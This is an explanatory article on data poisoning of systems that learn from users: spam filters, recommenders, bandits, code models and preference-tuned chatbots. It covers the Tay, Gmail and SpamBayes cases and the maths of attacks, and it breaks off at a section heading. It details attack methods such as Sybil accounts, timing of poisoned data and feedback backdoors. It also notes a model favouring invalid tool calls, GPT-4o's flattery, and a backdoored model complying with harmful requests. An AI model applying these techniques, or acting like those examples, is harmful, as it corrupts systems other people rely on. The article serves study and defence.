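# Corruption of online-learning systems by malicious users, and defences against it

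## How systems learn from their users, and how users can corrupt them

Many software systems keep learning after release from data that arrive while they are in use. This is called online learning. A spam filter changes its scoring when people mark emails as junk. A recommender reorders its suggestions according to what people watch or buy, and a chatbot's developer may collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and train the next version on them. Online learning lets a system adapt to things that appear after its original training, such as a new scam. It also gives every user a small influence over how the system treats everyone else.

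Some users abuse that influence by supplying messages, labels or ratings meant to change what a system learns. Researchers call this data poisoning, and each such item is a poisoned example. A spammer who sends a filter thousands of misleading emails, for instance, may change how it sorts other people's mail. Misspelling "lottery" to get one email past the filter is not poisoning, because it leaves the filter unchanged. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) calls attacks like the misspelling "exploratory" and attacks that undermine the learning itself "causative".

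According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), the first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted a program that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. NIST adds that poisoning is hard to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over the training process. Online learning removes much of that difficulty because the operator takes training data from the public.

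Malicious users can feed misleading examples to a model that updates continuously, rate a language model's responses dishonestly, or plant false statements in an assistant's memory. Operators can block messages based on their content, keep suspicious examples out of training, look for malicious accounts, cap what any one user can change, or slow the whole system down and undo bad updates.

### The learning loop

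All of these systems go through much the same cycle. A user does something the software can record, such as sending a message, marking an email, accepting a suggestion or pressing a button, and the operator logs it. A rule selects part of the log for learning, and a training process updates the system on that part. The operator then releases the new version to everyone, including people who contributed nothing, and logs users' reactions to it.

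*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, retrains its programming model, Composer, on users' reactions. The method is reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that is rewarded and less likely to repeat behaviour that is penalised. Software in the editor turns what users do after each response into reward signals. In each training cycle, the company gathers billions of tokens (fragments of words) from these interactions and uses them to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. It releases the adjusted model if tests show no significant decline. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that survived in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

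Users never see the step that selects which examples to train on, but it can strongly affect what the system learns. Cursor at first discarded every example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Invalid calls were therefore never penalised, and training came to favour them on tasks where Composer was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. This gap in the selection rule affected training without any attack by a user, but a person who knows the rule can probably look for such gaps on purpose.

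### Fast loops and slow ones

The delay between a contribution and its effect runs from seconds to months. At the fast end, the system updates on each example as it arrives. The standard method is online gradient descent, which Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, take as their basic learner. Write θ_t for the model's parameters at step t, x_t for the new example and y_t for its label. The update is

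θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η ∇ℓ(θ_t, x_t, y_t)

where ℓ measures the model's error on that example and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In words, the model moves a little in the direction that would have reduced its latest error. In this basic form no person and no test stands between the example and the change. According to NIST, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware classifier of VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, both updated continuously on newly received samples at the time when attackers tried to poison them.

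Cursor's products learn from their users within hours. Its Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. The company trains it on which suggestions people accept, so every press of the Tab key becomes a training label, whether or not the user thinks of it that way. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If p is the probability that the user accepts, a suggestion has an expected reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model to make suggestions only when p is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

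Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and collect the data for the next step. Composer's cycle takes about five hours. The cycles are short because the training method works best on reactions to the version it is about to change, so old data lose much of their value. Jackson and his co-authors call the approach unusual and note that most other providers of language models train on fixed datasets or use paid labellers, and release a new model every few months.

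The large chatbots belong to that slower group, though they also learn from users. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, and excludes business customers' data by default, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists users as a source of training information, along with the public internet, third-party partners, and the company's own trainers and researchers. Neither document gives a schedule for this training.

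Anthropic made a similar change in 2025, giving existing users of its Claude chatbot until 8 October to choose whether the company could train on their new or resumed chats and coding sessions (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). If they agree, Anthropic may keep the data for five years. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when someone presses thumbs up or thumbs down, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it. This includes conversations rated by commercial customers, whose chats Anthropic otherwise excludes from training by default.

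Developers use ratings of this kind for preference tuning, which makes responses that people rated well more likely and badly rated ones less likely. A poisoned rating may have no effect for a long time, which gives the developer time to find it. Privacy rules can make that harder. Anthropic removes the link between a rating and the user's identity before it uses the rating, and does not combine the rating with that user's other conversations. This protects the user, but unless someone counts the ratings per account before the link is removed, the people who train the model cannot tell whether a thousand ratings came from a thousand users or from one.

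An assistant with memory can learn from its users without training. It writes a note during one conversation, and the software adds the note to the text that the model reads in later ones. This takes effect at once and doesn't change the model's weights. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, describes in MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* how an attacker can persistently change a model's behaviour by getting it to add instructions or preferences to its memory. ChatGPT has separate settings for memory and for model improvement, according to OpenAI, so a person who has opted out of training may still have memory turned on. The damage from a poisoned memory usually stays within one account, but it spreads to other people when several users share the same memory or when the assistant acts on their behalf.

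### Tay

The best-known story of users corrupting a system is that of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay imitated the speech of a young American, and Microsoft aimed it at 18- to 24-year-olds. The company promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (Snopes, 2016). It had built the bot from anonymised public data and material by staff who included improvisational comedians. Within a day Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets. Some praised Hitler and others attacked Jews and feminists, and Microsoft took the bot offline.

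Microsoft's own statements about Tay are vaguer than most retellings, which say that internet trolls taught it to be racist. The company came closest to that account when it told reporters in an early email, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". A spokesperson then blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On 25 March Peter Lee, a corporate vice president of Microsoft Research, wrote that a coordinated attack had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". The company did not disclose what the vulnerability was, as The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) pointed out.

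The Verge, in an article that Zeus News links to, found that many of Tay's nastiest tweets repeated what users had written after the phrase "repeat after me". Repeating text on request requires no learning. In 2015 the media company Gawker got a Coca-Cola bot that retweeted messages from fans to retweet passages from *Mein Kampf*, as Fortune (2016) recalled. The result was just as embarrassing, but it didn't change how the bot would answer the next person.

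Two critics argued that the same was true of Tay. On the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), Russell Thomas, a doctoral candidate at George Mason University, rejected what he called the "blame AI" argument, that a bot will learn to be racist if people troll it for long enough. He argued that Tay's repeat function was a scripted rule left over from an open-source chatbot library called ALICE, and that Microsoft's testers should have removed it. *Repeat After Me*, by flyingpenguin, took up his analysis. Both critics inferred this from Tay's behaviour, without access to its code. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, it is not publicly known whether Microsoft built the function in or Tay learned it.

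Some of Tay's offensive tweets did not repeat words that users had dictated. In an otherwise dull conversation, a user asked Tay whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Tay may not have learned this from trolls that day, because Microsoft had also trained the bot on public data before launch. "TayAndYou - toxic before human contact", a commentary that Thomas linked to, blamed poor filtering of that data. Showing that users poisoned Tay would require comparing its answers to uninvolved users before and after the abuse, and tracing the difference to the abusive messages. Microsoft has the logs but has not published such a comparison.

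Later writers have mostly treated the question as settled. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) states that Tay learned the phrases it repeated and added them to its vocabulary. The paper also states that Tay had no filter on what it learned, yet it quotes Lee as saying that Microsoft had "implemented a lot of filtering". Both claims can be true only if Microsoft filtered the output and not the training data, which nobody has established. The paper also says Tay went from calling humans "super cool" to hating everybody "in minutes", although the two tweets in its table are more than twelve hours apart. According to MITRE's case record, which PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* reproduces, the repeat function skewed Tay's dataset until the bot produced abuse unprompted. NIST lists Tay as the first real-world poisoning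 attack.

They may be right, since Microsoft did advertise a bot that improved with conversation. But the public record firmly supports only the narrower claim that strangers found a way to make Tay publish their words under Microsoft's name. In the other incidents on NIST's list, the attackers were plainly targeting what the systems learned. Attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to teach its filter to let malicious mail through. On VirusTotal, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples from one family of ransomware, and the service began to misclassify that family.

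### What the attacker can do, know and want

To judge a defence, we need to know what kind of attacker it is meant to stop. Security researchers describe this in a threat model, which sets out what the attacker knows, wants and can do.

An ordinary user can add data but cannot edit what the operator has already stored. Wang and colleagues build this limit into their analysis, in which the attacker may insert at most K examples into the stream and cannot change the honest ones. Their "semi-online" attacker sees the whole stream of honest data in advance and can insert examples anywhere in it, while their "fully-online" attacker sees only the data that has arrived so far and can insert examples only at fixed moments. Real users are closer to the fully-online attacker because they cannot know what other people will contribute later, although they have more freedom over timing. Other papers assume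 a more powerful attacker. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019), the attacker alters each item on its way into training, which fits someone who has broken into the data pipeline better than an ordinary user.

An attacker may also be unable to control the label on an example. When someone uploads a file to a malware scanner, for instance, antivirus programs decide whether it counts as malicious. NIST calls this situation clean-label poisoning. Chatbot users are in nearly the opposite position, since they fully control the rating but can influence the model's response only through the prompt.

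The attacker's share, ν, is the fraction of the data used for learning that the attacker supplies. With K poisoned examples and N honest ones, ν = K/(N + K). Both counts include only the data selected for learning, not everything the system collects. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations in a month and users rate 20,000 of them. An attacker who supplies 200 of those ratings accounts for 0.02% of the conversations but 1% of the ratings. If the developer tunes the model on ratings alone, ν is 1%.

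Speed also matters, because a fast loop learns from a smaller batch. If Tab's 400 million daily requests were spread evenly and all of them went into training, a two-hour cycle would contain about 33 million. An attacker would need about 337,000 requests to make up 1% of that cycle's data, against about 4 million for a full day's. (Many requests produce no suggestion and so no label, which would lower both numbers.) One account making 337,000 requests in two hours would be easy to notice. If the attacker ran 3,000 fake accounts, which security researchers call Sybils, each would make about 112, an unremarkable number for a tool that runs on every keystroke. The threat model should therefore include the number of accounts an attacker controls as well as the attacker's share of the data. Organised groups can reach such numbers with real people.

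Whoever tests a defence partly decides how much the attacker knows. In a white-box test the attacker knows everything about the system, in a black-box test little beyond what any user can observe, and in a gray-box test something in between. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as a way to find the worst case. Designers have good reason to plan for the worst case, because a defence that works only while it stays secret may fail as soon as someone probes it patiently. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) borrows the argument from cryptography that one must assume the attacker knows which algorithm is running and how it works, not least because attackers can reverse-engineer it. Wang and colleagues likewise let their attacker know the exact rule by which the defence accepts or rejects examples. Companies also publish a good deal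 about their own systems, and Cursor's website, for example, outlines Tab's reward.

Attackers also want different things. Some want general damage, a system that works worse for everybody. Wang and colleagues express this aim as a sum: their fully-online attacker tries to make Σ ℓ(θ_t, x_t, y_t) as large as possible over all the honest examples in the stream, leaving out the attacker's own. NIST describes an early case in which researchers put long runs of words from legitimate emails into spam. The filter that trained on this spam began to reject honest mail. Others want targeted damage, meaning one chosen error, or a few, with everything else working normally. The spammer who wants a single campaign to get through is in this position, as is the competitor who wants a recommender to bury one product. (The literature has several overlapping vocabularies for this. *Wild Patterns* (2017) contrasts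 "targeted" with "indiscriminate" attacks, and warns that earlier papers had used the same pair of words for something else.)

Targeted damage is harder to detect than general damage. General damage lowers accuracy, so an operator who tracks accuracy will usually notice it. Targeted damage leaves the averages almost unchanged, and NIST calls such attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against". For example, Cursor's tests before each release would probably catch an update that made Composer worse at programming overall, but they would be much less likely to catch one that made it recommend a particular malicious software package, unless a test happened to cover that package.

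### Malicious, careless and dissenting users

A threat model describes the attacker's purpose, but the operator can see only users' behaviour in the log. A user who gives a correct answer a thumbs-down may want to damage the model, may have hit the wrong button, or may think the answer is wrong.

Careless users are easier to deal with than malicious ones because their mistakes are mostly unrelated and tend to cancel out in a large enough batch. Jackson and colleagues describe Composer's training signal as noisy and say that progress requires large batches. Averaging does not help when honest users err in the same direction. Many people like flattery, for instance, and in April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering, though no attacker was involved.

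Honest users who disagree with the majority are harder to tell from attackers. Some people report a political newsletter as spam because they never signed up for it, speakers of a dialect may reject the standard spelling, and members of a religious minority may mark down a chatbot's account of their faith. Within each group, the contributions differ from the average and agree with one another, as they do in a coordinated attack, so a statistical test for this pattern will flag them too. An honest message, example or user that the defence treats as malicious is called a false positive. The system loses more than a data point with each one, because online learning is supposed to pick up what the designers did not know, and much of that comes from people who are unlike the majority.

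Because attackers are rare, even an accurate test can flag more honest users than malicious ones. Suppose a service has 100,000 users, of whom 100 are malicious, and a test catches 95% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. The test flags 95 malicious users and 999 honest ones. If the operator discards the data of everyone flagged, more than nine in ten of the users affected are honest.

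## How poisoned examples move a continuously updated model

Online gradient descent takes one step per example, so an attacker who supplies some of the examples controls some of the steps. How far the model moves depends on how many steps the attacker controls, how large they are, when they come, and what honest users contribute in between. Most of these effects appear even in a model with a single parameter.

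### A filter with one parameter

Suppose a spam filter looks only at x, the number of times a message mentions a certain miracle cure. The label y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The filter uses logistic regression with a single weight θ, so it gives a message a spam probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). If θ is 2, a message that mentions the cure once gets 88%. If θ is 0, every message gets 50%, and if θ is negative, each mention of the cure lowers the spam probability.

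The usual measure of error for such a model is ℓ = ln(1 + e^(−yθx)), which is small when the label agrees with the prediction and large when it doesn't. Putting its derivative into the rule for online gradient descent gives the update that Zhang and colleagues use for logistic regression:

θ ← θ + η · yx / (1 + e^(yθx))

Suppose the learning rate η is 0.1 and a spammer gets one message with x = 1 into the training data with the label "not spam". The step is −0.1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about −0.088, so θ falls from 2 to 1.91. If an honest user had reported the same message as spam, θ would have risen by only 0.012, about a seventh as much as it fell, because the filter was already nearly right.

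The steps get somewhat smaller as θ falls, and about 29 wrongly labelled messages in a row bring θ from 2 to zero. Honest users would then have to send about 84 correct reports in a row to get θ back to 2.

Attackers rarely have the stream to themselves, however. Let a share ν of the examples carry the wrong label, with x = 1 throughout. The model stops drifting when the average pushes in the two directions are equal:

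(1 − ν) / (1 + e^θ) = ν / (1 + e^(−θ))

The solution is θ = ln((1 − ν)/ν). For ν = 10% this is ln 9, or about 2.2, and for ν = 1% it is about 4.6. At 2.2 the filter gives the message a spam probability of 90%, equal to the share of reports labelled spam. The attacker has made the filter less certain without changing any of its classifications, and if θ had started at 2, the filter would even have improved slightly. To bring θ down to zero in this way, the attacker would have to supply half of the data.

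### Size as well as number

Now let each poisoned message mention the cure ten times, so that x = 10. Starting from θ = 2, one such message lowers θ by about 1, and two in a row take it almost exactly to zero, which took 29 messages of the ordinary size. In a mixed stream the balance becomes

(1 − ν) / (1 + e^θ) = 10ν / (1 + e^(−10θ))

and for ν = 10% it holds at θ ≈ −0.02. The same 10% that left the filter at 2.2 now pushes it just below zero, and it starts to let through messages that nine reports in ten call spam. (With a learning rate of 0.1, θ does not rest at that value. If every tenth message is poisoned, each one knocks θ down by about 0.5, and the next nine honest ones bring it back to around zero.) In general, if poisoned messages are r times the size of honest ones, the attacker needs a share of 1/(1 + r) to bring θ to zero. That is 50% for r = 1, 9% for r = 10 and 1% for r = 100.

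Capping the size of accepted examples only slows an attacker down. Wang and colleagues proved that an attacker who can add a series of examples within the cap can bring the model as close as desired to a chosen target. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the precision, so each tenfold gain takes about the same number of extra examples. A tighter cap forces the attacker to use more examples, but it also excludes more honest data.

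In a model with many parameters, a poisoned example can shift several of them at once. Wang and colleagues showed the effect of this in two artificial tasks. In both, the attacker could add one poisoned example for every ten honest ones, and no example could exceed a size of 1. In the easy task, the input was a single number whose sign determined the label. Each honest example therefore contained everything the model had to learn, and the attacker could cause errors on at most 10% of the honest examples. The hard task had 10,000 parameters. A poisoned example could shift all of them slightly, but each honest example carried information about only one and so could correct only that one. In this task the attacker could, with a probability above 99%, cause errors on at least half of the first million honest examples.

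Their experiments on real data are consistent with this. When poisoned examples made up 10% of the stream, a tumour classifier with nine input features recovered quickly, but a film-review classifier with 100 features and weak defences made more additional errors than there were poisoned examples.

### When to strike

Later examples gradually reduce the effect of earlier ones. Near θ = 2.2, each new message with x = 1 removes about 0.9% of any earlier disturbance to the one-parameter filter, so half of the disturbance is gone after about 77 messages. The 0.9% comes from differentiating the update with respect to θ, which gives 1 − ηx²p(1 − p), where p is the filter's spam probability, here 0.9. Poisoning therefore works best shortly before the moment the attacker wants to affect, and an attacker who wants damage throughout has to start early and keep going.

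*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) introduced the terms "semi-online" and "fully online" for attackers with two different aims. The semi-online attacker maximises f(θ_T), the damage done by the final model. This fits a company that trains on a stream of data and then releases the result. The fully online attacker maximises Σ f(θ_t), the total damage over all steps, which fits a filter that is in use throughout training. Both attackers know the entire stream in advance and may alter up to K examples. A 2019 paper by Wang and colleagues introduced a more realistic fully online attacker, who sees only past data.

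Wang and Chaudhuri use the chain rule to calculate how changing one example would alter the model at every later step. They then shift the example in the most damaging direction, within fixed limits on its size. There are far too many combinations of K examples to try them all, so they choose which to alter in one of three ways. The "incremental" attack repeatedly alters whichever example currently has the largest effect. The "interval" attack looks for the best run of K consecutive examples. The "teach-and-reinforce" attack alters some examples at the start of the stream and spreads the remaining changes evenly over the rest.

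They tested these attacks on streams of 400 examples from four classification tasks, including spam detection and handwritten digit recognition. Without an attack, every model was more than 90% accurate. The incremental and interval attacks did the most damage to the final model, while teach-and-reinforce did the most over the whole run. When the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, attacks on the final model were concentrated at the end of the stream, and attacks on the whole run were mostly at the beginning. Flipping the labels of K examples did less damage than the best of the calculated attacks, so the damage depends on the attacker's skill as well as the number of examples changed.

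Many training procedures reduce the learning rate over time, but all three attacks worked better when it fell quickly, in proportion to 1/t, than when it fell slowly or stayed constant. Late examples can hardly move the model when the rate falls quickly, so the attacker poisoned the first ones, and the later updates from honest users' examples were too small to undo the damage. Wang and Chaudhuri conjecture that a model is most vulnerable when it depends heavily on a few examples, wherever in the stream they are.

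### Steering without knowing the future

A real attacker cannot know what honest users will send tomorrow. To find out how much this costs, Zhang and colleagues treat poisoning as a control problem, like keeping a vehicle on course in changing wind. At each step the attacker sees the current model θ_t and the next honest item z_t, and replaces that item with a_t. The step has a cost of

g = λ · g_nef(θ_t) + g_per(z_t, a_t)

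where g_nef ("nefarious cost") measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, g_per how heavily the attacker has altered the item, and λ how much the attacker cares about the first compared with the second. The attacker tries to minimise the total cost over time, with later costs counting somewhat less.

The attacker can choose how to alter the data stream using model predictive control. The attacker uses the data that have arrived so far to simulate a plausible sequence of future items, then plans the best alterations for the next several steps. The attacker makes only the first alteration, waits for the next real item, and plans again. Alternatively, the attacker can train an attack policy in advance by reinforcement learning, which works even if the attacker doesn't know the update rule.

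In one test, the victim was a program that sorts numbers into two clusters. The true centres were −1 and +1, the program's estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to move them to −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, the attacker's total cost was 3,643 if it did nothing. A greedy attacker, which minimised the cost of each step separately, reduced this only to 3,372. An attacker that planned ahead reached 1,265, and one that also knew all the future data reached 1,256. Planning therefore lowered the cost far more than knowing the future data did. The planner made large changes to the data at first to drive the model to the target, then needed only small ones to hold it there. In ten tests on real data, the planner matched the attacker that knew the future data in the seven where it could look 80 steps ahead. It did worse in the three where limits on computing time restricted it to 20.

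Zhang and colleagues also derived an upper bound on what an attacker loses by having to estimate the distribution of honest data. For data drawn from a finite set, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of items observed, so observing four times as many items halves it. All of this assumes honest data keep coming from the same distribution. Operators often choose online learning because their data change, and each change makes the attacker's estimate out of date. The attacker in this work can also rewrite every item, which a user cannot do. Still, operators whose data are stable should not rely on attackers being unable to predict future data.

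If the attack never stops, honest data may never fully correct the model. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) studies models that learn from a long series of datasets, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous version. The attacker knows the current model and alters some of the datasets. If the attacker systematically shifts a fixed fraction of them, then on some problems no method of this family can guarantee that the model's excess error shrinks towards zero as the series gets longer, even when each alteration is limited in size. The one-parameter filter behaves in much the same way, since a steady 10% of wrong labels holds it at 2.2 however long it runs.

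Hu and Duan can give guarantees in two milder cases. In the first, the attacker corrupts only a finite number of datasets and the operator compares successive updates. In the second, the attacker corrupts data often, but the alterations are limited in size and average out to zero. Systematic shifts are harder to defend against because a malicious shift can look statistically identical to a genuine change in the data, so a defence that blocks one would also block the other.

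### Stuffing a spam filter with ordinary words

Systems that learn without gradient descent have the same weakness. SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time, learns by counting words. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed how to make it useless. The filter's raw score for a word w is

P(w) = s / (s + h)

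where s is the fraction of the spam in the training data that contains the word, and h the fraction of the honest mail that does. If there is as much spam as honest mail, P(w) is simply the fraction of emails with that word that were spam. SpamBayes smooths these scores and combines the most informative ones into a score for the whole message. It files the message as honest up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

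The attacker sends emails that contain an entire dictionary. Recipients correctly mark them as spam, which raises the spam score of every ordinary word in them, so the attacker needs no false labels. Suppose the training data contain 5,000 emails of each kind, and "meeting" occurs in 100 legitimate emails and 10 spam emails. After 101 attack emails, its raw score rises from 0.09 to 0.52. The score of a rarer word, previously found in five legitimate emails and no spam, rises from 0 to 0.95.

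Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a collection of real emails, with most of the honest ones coming from the energy company Enron. With 10,000 training messages, 101 attack emails made the filter misclassify 36% of honest mail as spam or unsure. This version of the attack used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, which worked better than a standard dictionary because they included slang and common misspellings. The damage helps spammers because users who keep losing real mail will turn the filter off or search through the spam folder, and either way they see more spam.

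The 1% figure understates how much text the attack needs. Nelson and colleagues point out that when attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together, so the attacker's share of the words was about 86%. This is a more extreme version of the x = 10 case. An operator who counts only messages would miss this imbalance, though the attack emails would be very easy to spot by their length.

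A more selective attack needs fewer words. A contractor that wants a customer's filter to block a rival's bid can send the customer spam that names the rival, its products and its staff. In tests with 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target email changed how the filter classified that email 60% of the time. The attack would have little visible effect on the customer's other mail.

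### Systems that choose by trial and error

Recommenders and advertising systems often learn from their own choices. They use bandit algorithms, which repeatedly pick one of several options, observe a reward such as a click, and learn nothing about the options they did not pick. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine.) One common rule, ε-greedy, usually picks the option with the best average so far and occasionally picks one at random. Another, called UCB for "upper confidence bound", picks the option with the highest value of

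average reward + 3σ√(ln t / N)

where t is the number of rounds so far, N the number of times the algorithm has tried this option, and σ the noise in the rewards. The second term is a bonus for options that it has rarely tried.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who intercepts rewards and changes them before they reach the algorithm. The attacker wants the algorithm to keep picking a poor option, the target. To do this with little alteration, the attacker lowers the rewards of all the other options until their averages fall below the target's. The algorithm then tries these options less and less often, about log T times in T rounds, and the attacker has to act only when it does. The total alteration therefore grows only with the logarithm of time, so it doubles between a thousand rounds and a million. Raising the target's rewards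 instead would take far more alteration, because the attacker would have to change them in nearly every round.

In a simulation with two options, ε-greedy chose the worse one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 without it. UCB chose the worse one in all but 2 of 10 million rounds under attack, compared with only 156 rounds without it. Zuo's *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) gave the first lower bound on how much an attacker must change the rewards for an attack on UCB to succeed, along with an attack that nearly matches it. The paper suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than algorithms that choose partly at random.

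Jun and colleagues assume that the attacker can rewrite other people's clicks, which ordinary users cannot do, and can alter them by any amount. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) drops both assumptions. Its attacker can only add fake ratings within the normal range. The attacker waits until the algorithm has tried a competing option a certain number of times, then adds just enough of the lowest possible ratings to pull that option's average below a cautious estimate of the target option's average. UCB then does not choose the competing option for a period that grows exponentially with the number of ratings it has received. The number of fake ratings needed again grows only with the logarithm of time, even if the attacker has to spread them out in small batches to avoid attention.

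Zeng and colleagues simulated this with ten films and their average ratings from MovieLens, a public dataset, and made the least popular film the target. Over a million rounds, the algorithm chose that film 99.68% of the time. When the attacker added the same fake ratings at random moments, the algorithm chose it 0.02% of the time, probably because most of the fake ratings arrived after a film had already collected many genuine ones, which diluted them.

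The attack takes so little effort because the algorithm stops collecting the evidence that would correct its mistake. Users of a spam filter keep receiving and reporting mail whatever the filter does with it, but a film that the recommender never shows gets no new ratings through the recommender. On real platforms, unlike in the simulation, people also find films through search or friends. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that if ratings from these people keep arriving at a steady rate, the attacker may have to keep adding fake ones at a steady rate too. Their simulated system also accepted every rating without checking it or its sender, so 99.68% is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

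### Campaigns against Gmail

There is much less evidence from working systems. The most useful account is *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), by Elie Bursztein of Google. Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. As in the one-parameter example, the spammers supply typical spam with the wrong label and rely on the volume of reports.

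Bursztein does not disclose how many reports the spammers sent, what share of the training data these were, or whether they changed the filter. The campaigns show that attackers considered the method worth repeating, perhaps because it worked or perhaps only because false reports took little effort. Even a campaign that corrupted one part of the filter might not have got much spam delivered, because the other parts could still have caught it. Gmail combined a linear classifier, similar to the example above but with many more parameters, with a neural network, a system that tracks senders' reputations, and other methods that Google keeps secret.

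Attackers also use feedback to harm other people's content. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in Google's and Apple's app stores. The campaign needed many participants but no calculation. Bursztein found a post on a black-market forum that discussed how to use Google to take out a competitor. Both examples follow the strategy that needs less manipulation in the bandit attacks, which is to push rivals down rather than push one's own product up.

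## How ratings from ordinary users can change a language model

The spammers who attacked Gmail's filter wrote the emails it learned from, but a chatbot user can only prompt the model and rate its answers. An attacker can therefore reward or punish only answers the model already produces. A few hundred dishonest ratings can still change which answers a small model prefers, although the change often doesn't appear when people ask ordinary questions.

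### From ratings to training examples

When a user rates a response, the developer receives the prompt x, the response y and a label f, which is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. A language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x, and preference tuning raises or lowers these probabilities according to the ratings.

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate reward model to predict people's preferences, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to give responses that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on people's preferences but needs comparisons between two responses. *KTO* (2024), by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which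 can learn from ratings of single responses.

Both methods compare the model with a frozen copy of itself from before the tuning:

r(x, y) = ln [ π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is the frozen copy. For every response, r starts at 0. It rises to 0.69 if tuning doubles the response's probability and falls to −0.69 if tuning halves it.

KTO makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all ratings:

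loss = 1 − σ( fβ [ r(x, y) − z₀ ] )

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the function that gave the one-parameter spam filter its probabilities. The baseline z₀ measures how far the model's responses to the prompt have drifted overall from those of the frozen copy, and β sets how soon further changes stop reducing the loss. Every rating starts with a loss of 1/2. Training reduces the loss by making a response more likely after a thumbs-up and less likely after a thumbs-down.

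For DPO, the developer needs a winner y_w and a loser y_l for the same prompt, for instance from a user who saw two responses side by side and picked one. The loss is

loss = −ln σ( β [ r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ] )

It falls as the gap between the two responses grows, whether the winner becomes more likely or the loser less likely.

Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are cheaper, faster to collect and more plentiful than comparisons. In their tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO, which learns from such ratings, matched or beat DPO, which learns from comparisons. KTO matched DPO even with up to 90% fewer examples of good responses. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the full version of KTO's loss, which has separate weights for good and bad ratings so that a developer can make up for a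 shortage of either. This also helps an attacker, because if the developer counts every thumbs-up five times, each dishonest one also counts five times.

### Early attacks on preference data

Researchers have poisoned preference data since 2023, but at first they mostly assumed an attacker with powers that ordinary users lack. In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr used poisoned feedback to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger known to the attacker. With the trigger, the model complied with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused.

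Two projects from 2024 studied subtler changes. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), a malicious annotator in the RankPoison attack reversed preference labels. The reversed labels made a model's responses noticeably longer without doing much harm to its other behaviour. Tests with PoisonBench, a benchmark that covered many models, showed a log-linear relation between the share of poisoned preference data and the effect. Even small shares changed the models. The attacker in PoisonBench and similar studies typically controls both the prompt and the response, whereas RankPoison's annotator cannot write responses but works inside the developer's own labelling process.

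### Rewarding one answer out of two

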